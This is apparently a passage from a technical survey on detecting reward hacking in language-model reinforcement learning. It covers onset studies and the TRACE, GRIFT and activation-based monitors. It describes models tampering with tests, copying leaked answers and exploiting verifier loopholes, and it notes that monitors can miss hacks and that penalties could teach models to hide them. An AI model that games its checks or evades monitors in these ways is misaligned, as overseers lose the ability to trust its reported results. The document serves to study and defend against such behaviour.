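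Supervised detectors avoid this problem by using group labels or clean data, or by assuming that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core feature. Detectors in both supervised and reinforcement learning therefore need information or assumptions beyond the training record, so the limits that Moya and colleagues prove do not by themselves distinguish the two settings.

In supervised training, correct labels give the right answer for every training image. If the core feature also always agrees with the label, a few conflicting examples, in which the shortcut disagrees with the label, are enough to distinguish the core feature from the shortcut. In reinforcement learning, the training responses have no reliable labels, and a hack that the verifier always accepts produces no conflicting examples.

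### Training data that change with the model

A supervised dataset stays the same from one epoch to the next, so researchers can record when the network learns each image. In reinforcement learning, the prompts may stay the same, but the model writes new responses every time. A response may appear only once, so it has no learning time, and there is no direct counterpart to plotting the prediction depth of the same examples after every epoch. The responses to one prompt can also change from correct to hacked while the reward stays at 1.

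In reinforcement learning, the mix of training examples also changes as the model learns, because a model that produces more hacks trains on more of them. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the share of training images that show a bird on a mismatched background stays at 5% whatever the network learns.

Moya and colleagues derive the condition for the hacked share *q*, the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks, to grow. Let *s*_G, *s*_H and *s*_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of producing a correct, hacked and rejected response. Each gradient is the direction in weight space that makes its group more likely fastest. If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward and all three groups have some probability, the hacked share grows whenever

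(*s*_H − *s*_G) · (*s*_G − *s*_N) + *q*‖*s*_H − *s*_G‖² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the term before the plus sign correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. The other term, hack bias, is never negative. If the gradients stay fixed, it increases with *q*, because hacks make up more of the rewarded responses as *q* rises. Hacking can therefore reinforce itself, but negative leakage can outweigh the bias, and the gradients change as the model learns.

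In the simplest case, the model has one response of each kind and an adjustable softmax score for each. The leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2*q*, so the hacked share grows if it exceeds one half. The table tracks an invented model like this, in which the hacked response starts slightly more likely than the other.

| Point in training | Correct | Hacked | Rejected | Average reward | Hacked share |
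|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 0.50 | 60% |
| Later | 28.1% | 57.4% | 14.4% | 0.86 | 67% |
| Later still | 18.5% | 80.2% | 1.3% | 0.99 | 81% |
| Near the end | 9.7% | 90.1% | 0.2% | 1.00 | 90% |

The average reward rises throughout, while correctness first improves and then falls. At first, both accepted responses, the correct one and the hack, become more common as they replace the rejected one. Once few rejected responses remain, the hack can become more common only by replacing the correct response. Moya and colleagues saw correctness rise and then fall in a simulation where 30% of accepted responses were hacks at the start. With 50%, correctness fell from the beginning, and with 10% it kept rising.

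*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports larger experiments, with 325 training runs on programming tasks. It defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the responses are hacks. Models that hacked more at the start did not necessarily reach onset sooner. Onset also varied between runs with the same settings, so a single run is weak evidence of when hacking will start in another. Using five runs to predict the median onset of five others with the same settings gave an average error of 23.5%.

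### Many tokens instead of one prediction

An image classifier makes one prediction per image, so each image has one prediction depth. A language model makes a prediction for every token, so a 2,000-token response has 2,000 prediction depths. The settling rule that Hu used doesn't combine them into a single depth for the whole response.

One way to combine the layers is to count the tokens whose predictions settle in late layers. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's next-token probabilities at each layer with its final probabilities. It counts a token as "deep-thinking" if the two first become similar in roughly the last 15% of the layers. Unlike prediction depth, this rule ignores any later change away from the final prediction.

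In a response from GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model, words such as "and" and "is" settled at early layers, while the answer and the tokens after "+" and "=" settled at late ones. After the model first wrote the answer, "13", later repetitions of that token gradually settled at earlier layers. An answer can therefore settle early because the model has already worked it out in the text. This means that early settling of the final answer is no longer a sign of a shortcut, even if the task is hard.

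The share of deep-thinking tokens had an average correlation of 0.69 with accuracy across eight model variants and four maths and science benchmarks. The correlation varied widely and was −0.66 for one model on one maths benchmark, though each value came from only five groups of responses. These results also concern telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but a reward-hacking detector has to tell correct responses from hacked ones, and the verifier accepts both.

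Nearest-neighbour probes also need classes for the neighbours to vote on. Two correct programs may have almost no text in common, and the only label they share is that both passed the verifier. A probe using this label can show how early in the network the reward can be predicted, but not whether the response solved the task or exploited a flaw in the verifier.

### Hacks that the model first has to produce

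In Waterbirds, the water is in the images before training starts, so someone can count how often it appears with each kind of bird. In reinforcement learning, a reward hack depends on a flaw in the verifier, and that flaw may not be visible in the prompts. Training can reinforce the hack only after the model has produced a response that exploits the flaw. Searching the prompts for spurious features, or editing those features out, can therefore miss the hack.

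Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied how a model comes to exploit such flaws. They trained a small language model on maths problems with other language models as the verifiers, or judges. Before training, they measured how often the model produced each of 14 kinds of response that contained no real solution, and how often the judge accepted them. They combined these into a measure called exposure:

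exposure = responses per training step × share of that kind × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 responses per step, a kind of response that makes up 4% of the total and passes half the time receives about 5.1 rewards per step. A kind that makes up 0.3% and passes 90% of the time receives only about 0.7, even though the judge is more vulnerable to it.

Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses belonged to any of the 14 kinds, and no hacking developed in control runs of 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore first trained the model on a dataset that included some of these responses. Hacking then developed in 12 of 33 runs. The kind with the highest exposure took over first in all 12, while the kind that the judge accepted most often took over first in only six. The judges had these flaws from the start, but which flaw the model exploited first also depended on what it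 tended to write.

In some runs, the model later replaced its first hack with another kind of response that the judge accepted more often. Exposure measured before training did not predict these later changes, and a detector built to recognise only the first hack could miss the later one.

### Why hacking can start late

Methods such as JTT look for shortcuts early in training because networks tend to learn easy features first. In reinforcement learning, Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found that a model can try to hack, give up and later succeed. They trained two language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on medium and hard programming problems. The models could change the code that tested their programs, but no prompt told them to do so. The same three phases appeared in both models across five random seeds:

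| Training steps (approximate) | What the models mostly did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Often tampered with the tests | Most attempts failed |
| 10 to 25 | Tried to solve the problems | Few solutions passed |
| From 25 | Tampered in a different way | Most attempts succeeded |

After training, the two models hacked 99.9% and 78.9% of the test problems. A measurement at step 5 would have shown many tampering attempts that earned little reward, and one at step 20 would have shown mostly honest attempts. Neither would have shown that a different, more successful hack was about to take over.

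Whether and when the models returned to hacking depended on how much reward they could earn honestly. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, one model kept solving them and never returned to hacking, while the other, which solved fewer, still did. They also limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 shortened the honest phase and made successful hacking start earlier in both models. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts also taught the models what kind of output passes, but these experiments do not test that explanation.

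Difficulty mattered in the maths experiments too. Lyu and colleagues saw hacking in 12 of the 21 runs with hard problems after the preliminary training, but in none of the 12 runs with easy ones. On hard problems, few other responses earned a reward, so each accepted hack had about 2.6 times the advantage it had on easy problems. Deng and colleagues found that hacking began earlier when training started with easy problems than with many other orders. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct responses compete with the hacks. Successful hacking may therefore be easier than the task and still start long after the model has begun to learn the task.

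Onset is harder to define when the task has no single right answer. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a judge model scores responses against written criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the onset measurable by adding a known bias to the reward:

reward = judge's ordinary score + 0.5 if the response has a chosen feature

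They date the onset to the first step at which the smoothed average bonus and the smoothed share of high-scoring responses that have the feature both pass their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on health questions and on following instructions. The table shows the six runs in which hacking developed. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps, before hacking began in any run. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses. The last column shows how often the model could produce the feature when asked.

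| Task | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Produced on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 98.7% |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 100% |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 100% |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 66% |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 95% |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 95% |

Hacking tended to start later when the feature was less common in good responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature that often accompanies good work gets reinforced along with it. Ease of production does not explain the order, because the model could produce self-praise much more easily than the format but started hacking with it later. Six runs are too few to establish the cause. In two further runs, with a bonus for tone on instructions and for format on health questions, no hacking developed.

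A single response that praises itself or uses a favoured word may look normal, so hacking that starts late becomes clear only when one compares responses from different points in training. Two monitors that judged each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Wang and colleagues instead gave a language-model agent the prompts, criteria, responses and total scores from the whole run, but not the separate bonus. The agent compared early and late checkpoints to find what had changed, then narrowed down when the change began.

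It found hacking in all six runs and dated the onset with an average error of 20 steps. All six runs contained hacking, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. The comparison also requires a late checkpoint at which the feature is already common, so it can date the onset only after hacking is under way.

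## What detectors for reinforcement learning measure instead

Some detectors built for reinforcement learning measure how much of its written reasoning a model needs before it can earn the reward. Others use the weight changes that a response would cause in training, or the model's representations while it writes. These measurements replace the per-example labels and the layers at which predictions settle, which detectors for supervised training use.

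### How early the reasoning earns the reward

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model that copies a leaked answer may still write a page of plausible algebra first, so a text monitor (a second language model that reads the reasoning and judges whether it is a hack) can miss the copying. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, assume that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the task. Their method, TRACE, estimates how much of the page the model needed:

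1. Take a response that earned the reward and cut off its reasoning at several points.
2. At each cut, make the model answer immediately.
3. Score these answers with the same verifier as in training. For maths problems, the score is the share of five sampled answers that earn the reward.
4. Plot the score against the share of the reasoning kept. The area under this curve is the TRACE score.
5. Flag the response if its TRACE score is above the average for the model before reinforcement learning.

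The table gives two invented responses, with straight lines joining the points of each curve.

| Response | 0% kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a leaked answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |
| Solves the problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.325 |

If the original model averaged 0.4, TRACE would flag only the first response.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested TRACE on models they had trained on tasks with planted loopholes. In maths, either the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number, or the verifier also accepted any negative number. In programming, either the prompt contained a solution that the model was told not to use, or the verifier accepted any program containing the keyword "else". A response counted as a hack if it failed after they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one or repaired the verifier.

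They report F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For a small model trained with leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 in maths, compared with about 0.7 for a text monitor. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1. TRACE also detected a hack that was almost invisible in the reasoning. With the verifier that accepted negative numbers, some models reasoned normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. When forced to answer early, these models already gave negative numbers.

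Text monitors do better when the model has to reason to carry out the hack. When the prompt gave the answer as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, the model had to write out the calculation, and the monitor could detect that. TRACE cannot score a model that stops writing any reasoning, as the smallest model did with the "else" loophole.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues also present TRACE as a way to discover unknown loopholes. They divided responses into two clusters by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare the clusters. The model identified the disguised answers, but the prompt had already stated that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question. The experiment shows that TRACE scores separated the problems with hints from the others, but it is poor evidence that TRACE can reveal unknown loopholes.

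### Where the likeness to prediction depth ends

TRACE and prediction depth both measure how early an outcome is settled, but TRACE measures this by position in the text rather than by layer. TRACE also checks whether the model earns the reward, rather than whether it gives its final answer. Under the negative-number loophole, a model that answers −3 at one cut and −8 at the next has not settled on an answer, but it already earns the reward. Because the model uses all its layers to produce each forced answer, the score gives no information about depth. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest that the share of deep-thinking tokens, a layer-based measure from Chen and colleagues, might also detect hacking, but they did not test it.

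Easy questions cause false alarms for both measures. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) forced early answers from the large reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, in tests that did not involve hacking. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy started near chance and improved gradually. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, a probe could generally predict the final answer earlier in larger models, so a threshold set on one model may not suit another.

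Unnecessary text also raises the TRACE score. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that in five reasoning models, 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the model had first reached its final answer. Suppose a model that is not hacking reaches the answer after 800 of 1,000 tokens, which gives a TRACE score of about 0.2. If training then leads it to add 600 tokens of checking after the answer, the answer comes halfway through the reasoning and the score rises to about 0.5, although the model has not started to hack.

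Wang, Joshi and colleagues propose that comparing the original and trained models' scores on questions known to have no loophole could correct for this. The threshold can also be too high if the original model already hacks. The researchers expect that penalising high scores during training would teach the model to produce the hack only after the full reasoning, which would make TRACE useless as a detector.

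### Grouping responses by their gradients

One can also calculate which change to a model's weights would make it more likely to write a particular response. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, hypothesise that hacked and honest responses call for different changes even when the texts look alike. Their method, Gradient Fingerprint or GRIFT, works as follows:

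1. Compare the representations of each response before and after every layer, and choose the five layers that change them most. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and lower when they diverge.
2. Attach adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, to these layers and freeze the rest of the model. For each response, calculate the gradient of the loss on its tokens with respect to the adapter weights.
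3. Multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix to compress it to 1,024 numbers, then scale the result to a length of 1. This is the response's fingerprint.
4. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters with k-means.
5. Inspect the 16 responses closest to the centre of each cluster. The cluster with the larger share of honest responses gets the label "honest", and the other gets the label "hacking".

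SPARE also clusters examples, but it can identify the cluster that needs more weight by its small size. In reinforcement learning, cluster size doesn't reliably show which cluster contains hacks, because hacks may be rare at one checkpoint and common at the next. A person or model therefore has to look at the responses to tell. In the experiments, a strong language model did this without being told what the loophole was.

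The final score depends on the squared distances from a response's fingerprint to the two cluster centres:

hacking score = *e*^(−*d*_hack) ÷ (*e*^(−*d*_hack) + *e*^(−*d*_honest))

If the distances are 0.4 to the hacking centre and 0.9 to the honest one, the score is 0.62.

Wang, Pham and colleagues reused the leaked-answer tasks from the TRACE experiments and added multiple-choice logic puzzles, where a model can earn the reward by guessing. The table shows approximate F1 scores measured while hacking was present but not yet dominant.

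| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, first 15 training steps | 67% to 77% | At most 53% | At most 43% |
| Code | 80% | 60% | 10% |
| Logic puzzles | 80% | 60% | 40% |

TRACE did much worse in maths here than in its own paper. A likely reason is that Wang, Joshi and colleagues began their maths evaluation only once the hacking model earned more reward than an honest one. For the logic result, GPT-5 labelled a correct answer as a hack if the reasoning contained a serious error, so an honest attempt that reached the right choice through a mistake would also count as hacking.

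Inspecting the 16 examples was enough to identify the more honest cluster, but not to estimate how much of it was honest. In the code task, the inspecting model judged 94% to 100% of the examples from the "honest" cluster to be honest. A test that replaced the leaked solution with a wrong one put the share at only 55% to 59%, compared with about 9% in the other cluster.

GRIFT fails once nearly every response is a hack. By step 20 of the maths training, 92% of responses were hacks and F1 had fallen to 0.16, close to the score for identifying the honest 8% by random guessing. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so it probably split the hacks between the two clusters. Wang, Pham and colleagues consider detection less useful at this stage. But someone who first checks a model late in training would not know that more than 90% of responses were hacks, and would still get two clusters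 and a score for every response.

Gradients contained a clearer signal than the hidden representations alone. On maths, clustering the representations from the same five layers gave an F1 of 0.61 to 0.66 in the first 15 steps, and clustering embeddings of the text gave 0.50 to 0.58. A linear classifier trained on the representations stayed at 0.49. Simple features such as the number of words did not clearly separate hacked from honest responses.

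### Filtering the training data

Wang, Pham and colleagues also used GRIFT to repair models. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over, sampled new responses from that checkpoint and kept those with accepted answers. They then removed suspected hacks and fine-tuned the model on the rest. For maths and code, the table shows true accuracy, which does not count answers that depend on the leaked solution. It shows ordinary test accuracy for the logic puzzles.

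| Training | Maths | Code | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| On clean data | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |
| With the loophole, no intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Stopped early, no fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuned after TRACE filtering | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuned after GRIFT filtering | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

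Stopping early accounts for most of the rise in maths accuracy from 5.7% to 37.1%, since it gave 30.5% on its own. Selecting with GRIFT added 5.1 points over a random selection and 2.1 over TRACE, the latter a difference of about nine of the 440 test problems. The code result is better evidence that the quality of the filter matters, because both other selections left the model worse than before fine-tuning. Choosing when to stop also requires already knowing roughly how common hacking has become.

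### Recognising hacking in internal activations

A classifier can learn to recognize reward hacking from a model's internal activations if it is given examples. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, used examples from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that exploit how a task is graded. They trained two versions of each of three language models, one only on these hacks and the other only on ordinary instructions.

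The researchers recorded each version's activations, the numbers that make up its representations, in the last four layers as it wrote. A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents its input with many features, only a few of them active at once, converted the activations into 8,000 features. The researchers compressed these features further and used a linear classifier at each layer to estimate the probability that a token came from the hacking version. The monitor averages these probabilities over tokens and layers and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

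They then applied the monitor, unchanged, to versions trained on mixtures of hacks and ordinary examples. The table shows F1 scores, using GPT-4o's judgements of the responses as the correct labels.

| Hacks in the training data | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |

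The monitor transferred well to models with fewer hacks in their training data, though less well to Llama with 5% hacks. But each model family had its own monitor, trained on hacks from the same dataset as those in the mixtures. The experiment therefore does not show whether the monitor would detect a hack that a model discovers during reinforcement learning.

The signal's timing also differed between models. The estimated probability of hacking peaked early in Llama's reasoning and then declined, but it rose towards the end of Qwen's. A monitor that used only the beginning of the reasoning would work better for Llama than for Qwen.

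*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the labels used by Wilhelm and colleagues identify which version of the model wrote a response, not whether that response was a hack. The classifier could therefore learn other traits of the hacking version. Jiang and colleagues instead used a language model to label individual coding attempts, given the original and final tests, the code and the results of hidden tests. An attempt could be labelled a shortcut even if it did not earn the reward.

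This choice of label greatly affected how well the monitors worked. When the model could edit the tests, activation monitors trained to detect all shortcut attempts separated these attempts from honest work on the same problem with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.998, while those trained only on successful exploits had an AUC of 0.13 to 0.65. A monitor trained only on successes could miss behaviour like the failed tampering that Wu and Tang saw in the first steps of reinforcement learning.

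The monitor transferred unevenly to new kinds of hack. When Jiang and colleagues left test tampering out of the training examples, the AUC for detecting it was 0.76 to 0.82, compared with 0.99 for shortcuts within the solution. In a different programming environment, one version of the monitor scored 0.917, but the version that had done best in cross-validation scored only 0.634.

They also used the monitor as a penalty during reinforcement learning. With a strong penalty, the share of shortcuts among passing solutions fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the monitor stayed accurate as the model changed. A classifier based on word frequencies failed in the same role because its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14 as the model learned to write shortcuts with few comments. The prompts in these experiments explicitly permitted shortcuts, which were rare without that permission, so the percentages do not show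 how often models would take shortcuts on their own.

### Preparing a monitor before hacking appears

An activation monitor would be more useful if it were ready before the model began to hack. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested this approach with GPT-OSS-20B. They had another language model write examples in which the solver used a known exploit, considered it but solved the problem honestly, or never considered it. They then ran these examples through GPT-OSS-20B, when it still hardly ever hacked, and trained a monitor on its activations.

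They then froze the monitor and applied it to a version of the model that had learned to hack during 360 steps of reinforcement learning. It distinguished hacking tokens from others with an AUC of 0.995. Among 553 responses, it flagged every one that fixed rules had labelled as a hack and raised 14 false alarms. A language-model judge found passages related to an exploit in ten of these 14 responses. One of the ten committed to an exploit but ended before submitting any code.

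This is stronger evidence of transfer than the tests on mixed training data, because both the weights and the source of the text had changed. However, the token score excludes passages in which the model only considered hacking, which are probably among the hardest to classify. The researchers had also anticipated these exploits and described them in the training examples.

### Why the detectors do not contradict the impossibility proofs

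Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone is not enough to identify hacks. Their proofs also apply to gradients and activations calculated from the record, and to extra queries to the verifier, such as TRACE's forced answers. Detectors that use these signals can still work because each detector adds information or an assumption about which responses are hacks.

| Detector | What it adds to the training record |
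|---|---|
| TRACE | The assumption that hacks need less reasoning than honest solutions, and an original model that rarely hacks |
| GRIFT | Judgements of 16 responses from each cluster, and the assumption that hacks and honest responses form separate clusters |
| Monitor by Wilhelm and colleagues | A dataset of responses already known to be hacks |
| Monitor by Jiang and colleagues | Labels from a judge that sees the original tests and hidden test results |
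| Monitor by Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Written examples of exploits that the researchers expected |

The same measurement can therefore indicate a shortcut in one task but not in another. In a reading exercise, the model is supposed to find the answer in the prompt, so an honest response could have the same TRACE curve as one that copies a leaked answer to a maths problem.
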